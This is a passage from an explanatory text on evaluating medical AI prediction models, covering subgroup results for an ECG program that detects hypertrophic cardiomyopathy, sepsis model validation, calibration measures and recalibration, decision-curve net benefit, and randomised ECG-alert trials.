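The FDA's summary also breaks the results down by hospital and by type of patient:

| Group | Cases flagged | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
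|---|---|---|---|
| Brigham and Women's, Boston | 82 of 111 | 73.9% (65.0–81.2) | 98.9% |
| Massachusetts General, Boston | 75 of 107 | 70.1% (60.8–78.0) | 99.6% |
| Salem Hospital | 42 of 73 | 57.5% (46.1–68.2) | 99.0% |
| Women | 85 of 139 | 61.2% (52.8–68.9) | 99.5% |
| Men | 114 of 152 | 75.0% (67.5–81.2) | 98.7% |
| Under 40 | 32 of 38 | 84.2% (69.2–92.9) | 99.8% |
| 40 to 65 | 84 of 131 | 64.1% (55.6–71.8) | 99.0% |
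| Over 65 | 83 of 122 | 68.0% (59.3–75.7) | 99.0% |
| Black patients | 20 of 31 | 64.5% (46.9–79.0) | 99.2% |
| White patients | 149 of 223 | 66.8% (60.4–72.7) | 99.1% |

Sensitivity was about 14 percentage points lower in Salem than in the two Boston hospitals combined, with an interval of roughly 2 to 27 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is very uncertain. All three hospitals belong to one health system, Mass General Brigham, so the study provides little evidence about how much results would vary across the country.

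A hospital considering the program wants to know what sensitivity to expect there, and an average from other hospitals does not tell it. Statisticians use a prediction interval for this:

prediction interval = average ± t × √(variance between hospitals + variance of the average)

The multiplier t is 2.3 for ten hospitals but 12.7 for three, because three results are hardly enough to estimate how much hospitals differ. For Viz HCM, the resulting interval covers every possible sensitivity from 0 to 100%. This means that three hospitals are too few to rule out large differences, not that the program is likely to fail completely somewhere.

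The results for women and men show why the AUC alone is not enough to compare subgroups. The AUC was slightly higher for women (0.979) than for men (0.971), yet the program missed the disease in 39% of affected women and 25% of affected men. It also raised fewer false alarms among women. This suggests that women's scores are generally lower, so a threshold that suits men is too high for them. A lower threshold for women might correct the imbalance, but Viz.ai would have to test it on new patients.

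Some subgroups were too small to support any conclusion. The program flagged all seven Hispanic patients with the disease, and the FDA's summary gives an interval of 59.6% to 105.0% for this sensitivity, though sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. There were no cases among Native American or Pacific Islander patients. The summary also lists an analysis by make and model of ECG machine but gives no results.

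### How Viz.ai labelled the cases

Viz.ai selected the cases by diagnosis code before a cardiologist reviewed them, and some patients were labeled negative only because their charts did not mention the disease. Errors in those labels can bias the results in either direction. If five of the 25 false positives actually had the disease, the PPV at 0.2% prevalence would rise from 13.7% to about 17%. If instead 20 of the 2,880 people who were labeled negative and tested negative had it, the true sensitivity would be 64%.

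The positive cases were patients who already had a diagnosis, but the program is meant to find people without one. Doctors may have diagnosed these patients partly because their ECGs were obviously abnormal. If so, the program will miss a larger share of undiagnosed patients than of diagnosed ones.

According to the FDA's summary, the cardiologist confirmed the disease using either the Cornell or the Sokolow-Lyon criteria, two rules for detecting thickened heart muscle from the height of the waves on an ECG. The labels may therefore depend partly on the same ECG that the program analyses, which would inflate the program's agreement with them. It is unclear from the summary how much weight the cardiologist gave to these criteria compared with the images.

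### TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI and PROBAST+AI

Readers can find such problems only if researchers describe their methods fully. Two checklists cover what to report. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is for studies of prediction models, and *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) is for studies that measure how accurately an AI test diagnoses a condition. PROBAST+AI instead helps people judge whether a study is sound.

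| Tool | Typical user | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | A researcher reporting how a team built or tested a prediction model | 27 items, including the reasons for the sample size, differences between training and test data, results with intervals for key subgroups, and any analysis of variation between hospitals |
| STARD-AI | A researcher reporting the accuracy of a diagnostic test | 18 new or modified items added to an existing checklist from 2015, covering the datasets, the AI test and how researchers evaluated it, and possible bias against groups of patients |
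| PROBAST+AI | A reviewer, regulator or hospital assessing a model | 34 questions, 16 about how developers built the model and 18 about how researchers tested it |

A study can satisfy a reporting checklist and still be poor. For example, a company that tests its model on 30 patients from one hospital, and says so, has reported its sample size correctly. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for judging quality.

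PROBAST+AI assesses the quality of a model's development separately from the risk of bias in its test, because a carelessly built model can still undergo a fair test. Its questions cover participants and data, predictors, outcomes, and analysis. One question about outcomes is whether people determined the true diagnosis without using the model's inputs. For Viz HCM, this is doubtful because of the Cornell and Sokolow-Lyon criteria. Another question is whether the participants were representative. The many added cases are a weakness of the study in this respect, although Viz.ai corrected the PPV for them. Data leakage is less of a concern, because the FDA requires test hospitals to be separate from those used in training.

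### Alzheimer's models

Most digital biomarkers have no external validation study. In *Alzheimer's disease digital biomarkers multidimensional landscape and AI model scoping review*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined 86 AI models based on signals such as movement, speech and eye tracking. Only two studies externally validated their models, and only three calibrated them. The average AUC was 0.887 for 21 models of Alzheimer's disease and 0.821 for 45 models of mild cognitive impairment, but almost all the evidence comes from the developers' own datasets.

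Xia, Duffner and colleagues, in *Diagnostic and prognostic multimodal prediction models in Alzheimer's disease*, found that more than half of the Alzheimer's models that combine several kinds of data were trained on data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large research project. Good results from ADNI therefore do not independently confirm one another. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a 2026 review, warns that overlapping sites and repeated scans of the same people can inflate results from such datasets, and describes a test in an independent health system as more informative.

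Yu, Mulholland and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies in *Multimodal AI for Alzheimer Disease Diagnosis*. Average accuracy was highest, at about 96%, on datasets that researchers had collected themselves, which were small and usually from one centre. The average for diagnosis with ADNI data was 92.5%, and speech models tested across languages had an accuracy of 77%. The models were given different tasks, so differences in the data do not explain the whole gap. Yu and colleagues judged 61% of the studies to be at high risk of bias in how they selected patients, and high accuracy in a small, selected group is weak evidence of how accurate a model would be in a memory clinic.

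### Sepsis models

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection and needs quick treatment. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, built a model that repeatedly calculates each inpatient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it in 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

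The researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital first. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had changed the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use.

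A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found that timing accounted for much of the Epic model's apparent accuracy. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors began to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the AUC was about 0.5, no better than chance. Doctors order tests and antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so a model that uses those orders can appear to predict sepsis that doctors have already recognized.

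Some newer tools avoid this problem because they are used only when a doctor already suspects an infection. One of these, Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA authorised in 2024, combines blood tests with other patient data. Bhargava and colleagues reported in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (2024) that its AUC was 0.81 in hospitals that had not contributed training data.

Bayesian Health's monitor has a harder task because it checks every inpatient continuously and is meant to flag sepsis before a doctor suspects it. Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, a company press release from May 2026, gives a sepsis prevalence of 2% to 4% in acute care but 20% to 40% among patients already suspected of having it. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a positive predictive value of 77% at a prevalence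 of 30%, but only 20% at 3%.

The company cites 2022 research on 764,707 patient encounters at five hospitals, 17,538 of them (2.3%) with sepsis. The monitor's sensitivity was 82%, and doctors confirmed about one in three of the cases it flagged. At that prevalence, the Epic model's sensitivity and specificity in Michigan would give a positive predictive value of about 4%, so the newer system looks far better.

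However, the comparison is rough because the studies defined sepsis differently, and doctors who confirm an alert have already seen it, so their judgement is not independent. The five hospitals also belonged to Johns Hopkins, where the company's founder had developed the system. Stronger evidence would come from a test of the cleared version in an unconnected health system, with reviewers who do not know which patients it flagged.

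### One external study or repeated local tests

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), a letter in *Nature Medicine*, argues that hospitals should rely on recurring local validation instead. External validation has become the final test before use because researchers rarely carry out the real-world studies that should follow it. Yet a good result from three hospitals does not establish that a model works in a fourth, or that it will still work there in two years. Developers also update models often, so an old study may describe a version that nobody uses.

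A hospital that had run the Epic model silently on its own patients for a few months, without showing doctors the alerts, could have discovered the problem before relying on it. With 20,000 admissions a year and sepsis in 5% of them, a hospital would have 1,000 cases a year, enough to measure sensitivity to within about 3 percentage points. Silent testing also prevents the alerts from affecting the results. Once doctors can see them, a correct warning can look like a false alarm if it leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis.

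Local validation is much harder for a rare disease. If a hospital records ECGs from 20,000 people a year, about 40 of them will have hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. To find all 40, the hospital would have to scan thousands of people whom Viz HCM had not flagged, and even then it could estimate the program's sensitivity only to within about 14 percentage points. It could measure the PPV more easily by following up the 200 or so people with a positive result, but this would not show how many cases the program missed.

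Local tests also come too late to help a hospital choose between products it has not yet installed, and they can repeat local mistakes. If a model is fitted to one hospital's coding habits, a test against that hospital's codes will make it look accurate. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) still stress external validation and tests of how well a model withstands changes in its data.

The case for repeated local testing is strongest for common conditions that can be diagnosed promptly and reliably, but local tests should supplement external ones rather than replace them. Van Calster and colleagues' three sources of variation are also a reason to collect evidence from many places and periods. For rare diseases, hospitals that use the same version of a program could pool their results, provided they also report them separately by site and type of machine.

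## Calibration of predicted risks

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease. Many external tests report only sensitivity, specificity and the AUC, which do not measure calibration, so it needs to be checked separately.

### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

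Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and a model gives each of those 100 a risk of 4% and everyone else a risk of 1%. Every sick person scores higher than every healthy one, so the AUC is a perfect 1. But the predicted risks add up to only 13 of the 100 cases. A patient told "4%" will probably be reassured, although everyone given that figure has the disease.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in 894 women, and dividing every probability by 100 would not change it. No woman's estimated risk could then exceed 1%, and surgeons who relied on the estimates would never choose the more extensive operation used for cancer.

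A model can also be well calibrated without distinguishing patients who have a disease from those who don't. If 10% of patients have the disease, a model that gives everyone a risk of 10% is well calibrated, but it has an AUC of 0.5 and is useless for deciding whom to examine first.

Poor calibration can outweigh a slightly better AUC. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two models of 10-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. The AUC was 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At the usual treatment threshold of 20% risk, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. NICE Framingham would have selected 206 because it overestimated risk. Choosing the model with the higher AUC would therefore have led to unnecessary treatment.

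### Four levels of calibration

In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues define four increasingly strict levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong. A model that reaches one level also meets the requirements of those below it.

Mean calibration requires the average predicted risk to equal the share of people who have the condition. The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio:

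O:E ratio = number of people with the condition / sum of the predicted probabilities

Of the 894 women in the ADNEX test, 434 had a malignant tumour, but the model's probabilities added up to only about 353. The ratio of observed to expected cases (O:E) was therefore 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.29). A ratio above 1 means that the predictions were too low on average.

The calibration intercept expresses the same error on a different scale. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), where p is its probability, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, and one of 80% has odds of 4 and a logit of 1.39. The intercept is the amount researchers would have to add to every logit to make the average predicted risk match the observed event rate, so its ideal value is 0. For ADNEX it was 0.81, so the odds of cancer were about 2.2 times as high as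 the model predicted.

Neither the O:E ratio nor the calibration intercept detects errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives 500 patients a risk of 10% and another 500 a risk of 50%, for a total of 300 expected cases. If 100 patients in the first group and 200 in the second have the disease, the real risks are 20% and 40%, but the O:E ratio is still 1 and the intercept is still 0.

Weak calibration requires the spread of the predictions to be right as well. To measure it, researchers fit a straight line to the logits:

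logit of observed risk = constant + slope × logit of predicted risk

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, as in the example above, where it is 0.45. Overfitting often causes this, because a model that has fitted noise exaggerates the differences between patients. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close to the average. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), so its predictions, though too low, had about the right spread.

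A model can have a perfect intercept and slope and still be wrong for many patients, as in this invented example:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected cases | Observed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 90 |

A model can have an observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio of 1, a calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 1, yet still predict a risk of 50% for patients whose actual risk is 30%, the same as that of patients with a predicted risk of 20%. The slope does not reflect this because it describes a straight line, and the errors here follow a curve.

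Moderate calibration rules out such errors. It requires that, among people given the same predicted risk, the share who have the condition equals that risk. Researchers check this with a calibration curve, which plots the observed share against the predicted risk and follows the diagonal if the model is perfectly calibrated. Few patients have exactly the same predicted risk, so a smoothing method such as loess estimates each point on the curve from patients with similar predictions.

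*Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* evaluates a model that predicts cancer of the digestive tract in people with iron deficiency anaemia. Predicted risks were close to observed risks up to about 17%, but a predicted risk of 30% corresponded to an observed risk of about 20%. This error would have little effect on referrals, because about 92% of patients had predictions below 17.5%, and a patient at 20% needs urgent tests just as much as one at 30%. However, a doctor should not quote the 30% figure to a patient.

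Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 people with the condition and 200 without it for a reliable calibration curve. In small studies, they accept the calibration intercept and slope alone.

A perfect calibration curve can still hide differences between patients who have the same predicted risk. If a model gives 100 women and 100 men a risk of 20%, and 10 of the women and 30 of the men have the disease, the curve looks perfect at that point because 20% of the whole group has the disease. Strong calibration requires the prediction to be right for every combination of the model's inputs, which Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues say occurs "only in utopia". Researchers can realistically plot a separate curve for each important subgroup instead. For Viz HCM, which missed more affected women than men, they should start with separate curves by sex.

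### Why binned errors depend on the bins

Machine-learning papers often summarise calibration as a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort patients into groups, or bins, by predicted risk. They find the gap between the average prediction and the observed share in each bin, and then average the gaps:

ECE = sum over all bins of (patients in bin / all patients) × |observed share − average prediction|

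The ECE depends on the choice of bins. With one bin for each row of the table above, the gaps are 10, 20 and 10 percentage points, and the ECE is 13.3. If the first two rows share a bin, its average prediction is 35% and its observed share is 30%, and the ECE falls to 6.7. With a single bin for all 300 patients, it is 0. The predictions are the same, but overestimates and underestimates cancel when they fall in the same bin.

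Narrow bins can also mislead, because they contain few patients. Ten patients with a true risk of 10% will include one case on average, but often none or two by chance. With such bins, the ECE would average about 7 percentage points even if every predicted risk were correct. The ECEs of two models are therefore comparable only when they are calculated with the same bins and similar numbers of patients.

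The integrated calibration index averages the distance between the smoothed calibration curve and the diagonal, so it needs no bins, but its value depends on the smoothing method. Neither this index nor the binned one shows whether the predictions are too high or too low.

Older papers often report the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which also groups patients and produces a p-value. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues call it outdated. Its result depends on sample size as well as calibration, so a badly calibrated model can pass in a small study and a model with a trivial error can fail in a very large one.

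### Logistic recalibration

Researchers can often correct a model's probabilities without changing the model itself. In logistic recalibration, they take patients whose diagnoses they know and estimate two numbers, a and b:

new logit = a + b × old logit

Suppose a is −0.5 and b is 0.6. A prediction of 80% has a logit of 1.39. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.83, and subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.33, which corresponds to a probability of 58%. For a prediction of 10%, the logit changes from −2.20 to −1.82, and the probability rises to 14%. With these values, predictions move towards about 22%, so the correction suits a model whose predictions are too extreme.

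Recalibration keeps the patients in the same order as long as b is positive, so it cannot improve the AUC. It does change which patients are above a given threshold. After this correction, a hospital that acts on risks of 50% or more would act only on patients whose old prediction was at least 70%.

If only the average predicted risk is wrong, researchers can keep b at 1 and estimate a alone. If the calibration curve bends, adjusting a and b is not enough, and researchers need a more flexible correction, or they can refit the model. For the 300 patients in the table, for example, the best values are a = 0 and b = 1, which leave every prediction unchanged.

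Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model that estimates the risk of narrowed coronary arteries. Researchers built it with data from 5,677 patients at 18 centres and tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The calibration intercept was −1.04, so the predicted risks were too high on average, and the slope was 0.63, so they were also too extreme. Refitting the model by estimating each predictor's weight again from the Innsbruck data improved the calibration.

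A hospital that buys a locked program can't refit it, and can recalibrate it only if the software outputs the score. The hospital then needs to check the new probabilities on other patients, because the calibration intercept and slope will automatically be perfect in the patients used to estimate a and b.

### Adjusting for prevalence

A hospital may have no confirmed diagnoses to use for recalibration but still know roughly how common a disease is. It can then adjust the odds for the difference in prevalence:

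new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new population / odds of disease in the original sample)

Viz.ai's test sample for Viz HCM had a prevalence of 9.1%, compared with about 0.2% in the general population. The odds of disease are therefore 0.1 in the sample (0.091 / 0.909) and 0.002 in the population (0.002 / 0.998). A patient with a calibrated risk of 60% in the sample would have odds of 1.5. The corresponding odds in the general population would be 1.5 × 0.002 / 0.1 = 0.03, or a risk of about 3%.

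The patient's ECG raised the odds of disease in the sample from 0.1 to 1.5, so such a score is 15 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The adjustment keeps this factor of 15 and changes only the starting odds. The adjusted risk therefore depends heavily on the prevalence. Published estimates for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy range from 0.2% to 1.4% of adults, according to *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy From Standard Electrocardiogram* (Park, Kermanshahchi and colleagues, 2026).

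| Prevalence | Risk for the same score |
|---|---|
| 9.1% | 60% |
| 1.4% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 7% |
| 0.2% | 3% |

Samples with added cases also distort measures of calibration. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* recommends weighting patients in such studies to match the full group they came from. For Viz.ai's sample to represent a population with a prevalence of 0.2%, each of its 2,905 people without the disease would have to count as 50.

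The adjustment works only if scores have the same distribution at both hospitals among people with the disease, and also among people without it. Scores among people with the disease can differ if the hospitals see different forms of it. Park and colleagues ran Viz HCM on ECGs from 150 patients with MRI-confirmed disease at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. It flagged 24 of the 29 patients whose heart muscle was thickened mainly at the tip, but only 59 of the 114 with thickening mainly in the wall between the ventricles. Two hospitals with the same prevalence but different proportions of these forms would need different adjustments. Undiagnosed patients may also score lower than the diagnosed patients in a test sample.

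The people without the disease can differ too. High blood pressure and a narrowed aortic valve also thicken the heart muscle. The program raised no false alarms among the 83 people without the disease at Cedars-Sinai, but their scans showed no sign of any heart muscle disease. In a clinic with many older patients who have high blood pressure, high scores would probably be more common among people without the disease, and the factor of 15 would be too large.

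The assumption failed badly in the Innsbruck test. Narrowed arteries were more common there than in the original data (44% compared with 31%), so adjusting for prevalence would have multiplied the predicted odds by about 1.75. But the predictions were already too high, and the adjustment would have made them worse.

### The Mount Sinai study of Viz HCM

Viz HCM flags patients for doctors based on a score from 0 to 1, which Park and colleagues describe as a probability. They used a threshold of 0.84. If the score were calibrated for the general population, at least 84% of people above that threshold would have the disease. But Viz.ai's positive predictive value at a prevalence of 0.2% was only 13.7%. Even if the company used a somewhat different threshold, the score can't be read as the probability of disease in that population.

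In a study published in *NEJM AI* in April 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, converted an AI algorithm's scores for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy into probabilities. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Algorithm Can Help Identify High-Risk Heart Patients*, they ran the algorithm on nearly 71,000 patients who had an ECG between March 2023 and January 2024, and it flagged 1,522. Mount Sinai's *Calibration of AI Algorithm Scores Can Help Identify High-Risk Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy Patients* reports that cardiologists reviewed the flagged patients' records and images to decide who had the disease. The researchers used logistic regression to turn each flagged patient's score into a probability, and found that the probabilities matched the observed share of patients with the disease. A doctor could then tell a patient "you have about a 60 percent chance" of having the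 disease, rather than only that the software had flagged them.

With the sensitivity and specificity from Viz.ai's test and a prevalence of 0.2%, the program should have flagged about 700 of the 71,000 patients, but it flagged more than twice as many. If higher prevalence at Mount Sinai explained all the extra flags, about 61% of the flags would have been correct, compared with only about 6% if the extra flags were all false alarms. The number of flags fits both explanations, so no adjustment for prevalence could have produced reliable probabilities without the diagnoses from the cardiologists' review.

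The researchers fitted the conversion only to flagged patients, so it provides no evidence about anyone below the threshold. For patients above it, the probabilities let doctors see those at highest risk first. The researchers warn against using the probabilities to drop lower-risk flagged patients from review. Among 200 flagged patients, each with a 5% risk, about ten would have the disease.

Viz.ai sponsored the study, and its corresponding author, Joshua Lampert, is a paid consultant for the company. The researchers say it is not yet known whether this kind of local calibration works in other settings, and they plan to extend it to other health systems. An independent team should also have cardiologists review a mix of flagged and unflagged patients without knowing who was flagged.

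Other hospitals would also have to decide how to handle patients who already have a diagnosis. Cleveland Clinic's *AI Enhanced ECG Analysis Shows Strong Accuracy in Detecting Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* reports that the program found 63 undiagnosed cases there, or 5% of the ECGs it flagged. If many of the patients used for calibration already have a diagnosis, the resulting probabilities will be too high for a patient whose doctors have never suspected the disease.

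### Which measures to report

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists what every study should report:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, which weighs correct positive results against false alarms
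- a plot of the predicted probabilities, drawn separately for people with and without the condition.

They judged each measure by two criteria. It should be "proper", meaning that a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected result. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or correctly account for the costs of different mistakes. Seventeen measures met both criteria and 14 met one. The F1 score, which several of the voice-recording studies used, met neither. It ignores people whom the model correctly identifies as healthy, and its value changes if researchers swap the labels for sick and healthy.

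Accuracy, the share of patients whom a model classifies correctly, is not proper at most thresholds, meaning that it can be higher for a model with wrong probabilities than for one with correct probabilities. Suppose every patient in a group has a true risk of 30%, and doctors act on risks of 10% or more. A model that gives everyone the correct 30% classifies them all as high risk and is right 30% of the time, while a model that gives everyone 5% classifies them all as low risk and is right 70% of the time. Similarly, recalibrating ADNEX improved its probabilities but made its accuracy and F1 score at the 10% threshold markedly worse.

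The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, is a proper scoring rule and works well for comparing models on the same patients. It is hard to interpret alone because it mixes discrimination with calibration and depends on prevalence. A model that predicts the prevalence as every patient's risk has a Brier score of 0.25 if half the patients have the disease and 0.01 if 1% do, although it is equally uninformative in both cases.

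The most useful measure of calibration depends on the type of validation. In internal validation, the average predicted risk should match the observed rate almost automatically. The calibration slope is more informative because it can reveal overfitting. In external validation, researchers need the whole calibration curve.

Calibration is still a weak point in practice. Chen, Huang and Hou (2026) drew on 77 publications in *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* and named calibration as one of the obstacles to wider use of AI for ECGs.

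### Measurements and yes-or-no flags

Calibration in this sense applies only to probabilities. Engineers also use the word to mean adjusting a device's readings to match a known standard. For a watch that measures heart rate, the evidence that matters is its bias and limits of agreement with a reference measure. If software then uses the heart rate to calculate a risk, that risk needs calibration. CaRi-Heart needs evidence of both agreement and calibration, because it reports a measurement of the fat around the arteries and a risk of death.

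Tempus's uncalibrated score is acceptable because doctors see only a yes-or-no flag, not a probability. They need the sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold, and the predictive values at a realistic prevalence. The FDA's requirements for Viz HCM's type of device list these as examples of performance measures and do not mention calibration.

The positive predictive value gives some of the same information as a calibrated risk, because it is the average risk among flagged patients. However, a group with an average risk of 13.7% may include some patients at 5% and others at 60%, and a doctor who sees only the flag can't tell them apart.

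Calibration still matters when a model gives the doctor only a yes-or-no flag, if the flag's threshold is a probability. If a guideline recommends treatment at a risk of 20%, the model has to be accurate around 20%. NICE Framingham selected too many men because those it predicted to have a 20% risk had a lower actual risk. Predicting 80% for a patient whose true risk is 60% would not change the treatment decision, since both are above the threshold.

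## From accuracy to benefit for patients

An accurate, well-calibrated risk estimate helps a patient only if someone acts on it and the action works. Suppose an ECG program correctly estimates that a woman has a 60% chance of having a low ejection fraction. If her doctor never opens the message, nothing changes for her. If the doctor confirms the condition but she can't tolerate the drugs for it, the diagnosis doesn't improve her health. The program can also do harm overall if its false alarms send so many healthy people for echocardiograms that sicker patients have to wait.

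Researchers can use a calculation to weigh false alarms against the cases found, but they need a trial to find out whether doctors act on a result and whether their patients do better.

### The trade-off in a threshold

A threshold contains a judgement about how many false alarms one correct result is worth. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use prostate biopsy as an example. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. Nine of those ten men have the biopsy for nothing, so the doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For any threshold t:

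harm of an unnecessary intervention / harm of a missed case = t / (1 − t)

A father of young children may want a biopsy at a lower risk of cancer than an older man who dislikes invasive procedures. The threshold also depends on the procedure. A threshold of 2% or 3% is hard to justify for a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for a skin biopsy.

The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients. Among patients with a 10% risk, it prevents a heart attack in 1% and harms 1%, so it is worth taking only if the risk is above 10%. If it lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. If it did not lower the risk at all, it would not be worth taking at any level of risk, however accurate the prediction.

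### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the threshold to put true positives (TP) and false positives (FP) among n patients on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a program flags 60 of them along with 200 healthy people. At a threshold of 10%, each false positive cancels a ninth of a true positive:

net benefit = 60/1,000 − (200/1,000) × 0.1/0.9 = 0.060 − 0.022 = 0.038

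A net benefit of 0.038 is equivalent to finding 38 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Treating everyone would reach all 80 ill patients but also 920 healthy people, for a net benefit of 0.080 − 0.102 = −0.022. That is worse than treating no one, which always has a net benefit of 0.

Compared with treating everyone, using the program avoids treating 720 healthy people but misses 20 ill ones. Each missed illness counts as much as nine unnecessary treatments, so the net benefit is equivalent to avoiding 540 unnecessary treatments without missing anyone who is ill.

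The best choice changes with the threshold:

| Threshold | Use the program | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.038 | −0.022 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.007 | −0.227 | 0 |

A decision curve is a graph of these values across the range of reasonable thresholds. (The table assumes a fixed yes-or-no flag. If a model outputs probabilities, the numbers of true and false positives also change with the threshold.)

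*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains that a program is better than treating no one only if the share of flagged patients who are ill is above the threshold. A program is better than treating everyone only if the share of unflagged patients who are ill is below the threshold. Here those shares are 23% (60 of 260) and 2.7% (20 of 740), so the program is the best choice at thresholds between 2.7% and 23%.

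The rule also applies to Viz HCM, whose positive predictive value is 13.7% in the general population. Acting on its flags is better than ignoring them only if the action is worth taking for a patient with a 13.7% chance of having hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. An echocardiogram probably meets that condition, but implanting a defibrillator does not.

### Limits of decision curves

Poor calibration can make using a model with a good AUC worse than using no model. Hoessly explains that when a model overestimates risk, low-risk people get treated, which at high thresholds can be worse than treating no one. If the model underestimates risk instead, high-risk people go untreated, and at low thresholds this can be worse than treating everyone.

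Two programs can also have the same net benefit but different numbers of true and false positives. At a threshold of 10%, a program with 50 true and 110 false positives per 1,000 patients has a net benefit of 0.038, the same as the one above with 60 true and 200 false positives. A clinic with a long waiting list for scans would have good reason to prefer the first, which flags fewer patients.

Specialists disagree about how much statistical uncertainty matters. Vickers and colleagues argue that someone who has to choose should take the option with the highest expected benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty. A hospital deciding whether to pay for new software should want to see the uncertainty, because it also has the option of waiting for more data.

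The most serious limit of the net benefit calculation is that it assumes the prediction leads to an action and takes the value of that action from the threshold. *Incremental Prognostic Value of Albumin-Anchored Inflammatory Ratios Beyond a SOFA-Based Model* (2026) reports that adding a blood measurement to a model that predicts death in intensive care raised the model's net benefit at thresholds from about 30% to 90%. But no particular treatment follows from a predicted risk of death, so those thresholds do not correspond to any decision, and the paper acknowledges that its decision curve cannot show that the measurement improves outcomes.

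### EAGLE and the Taiwanese mortality trial

The EAGLE trial tested whether an ECG program leads to more diagnoses of low ejection fraction. Its researchers randomly assigned 120 American primary care teams to receive the program's results or to continue as usual, and followed 22,641 patients without known heart failure. Assigning whole teams kept doctors who saw the alerts from also treating the comparison group. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that after a positive result, the doctor received an email suggesting an echocardiogram, then reminders if they neither ordered one nor explained why not.

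*The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that within 90 days, doctors newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients in the program group and 1.6% in the other group. That is about one extra diagnosis per 200 patients, without a significant increase in echocardiograms. The trial did not establish whether those patients lived longer. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* combined the trial's results with a simulation of the rest of the patients' lives, so the long-term benefits it reports are estimates.

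Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, measured deaths directly. They randomised 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan, treated by 39 physicians, to have any ECG alerts either sent to their physician or withheld. The program estimated each patient's risk of dying and issued a warning if the score was above the 95th percentile of an earlier reference group. About one patient in ten scored above this threshold.

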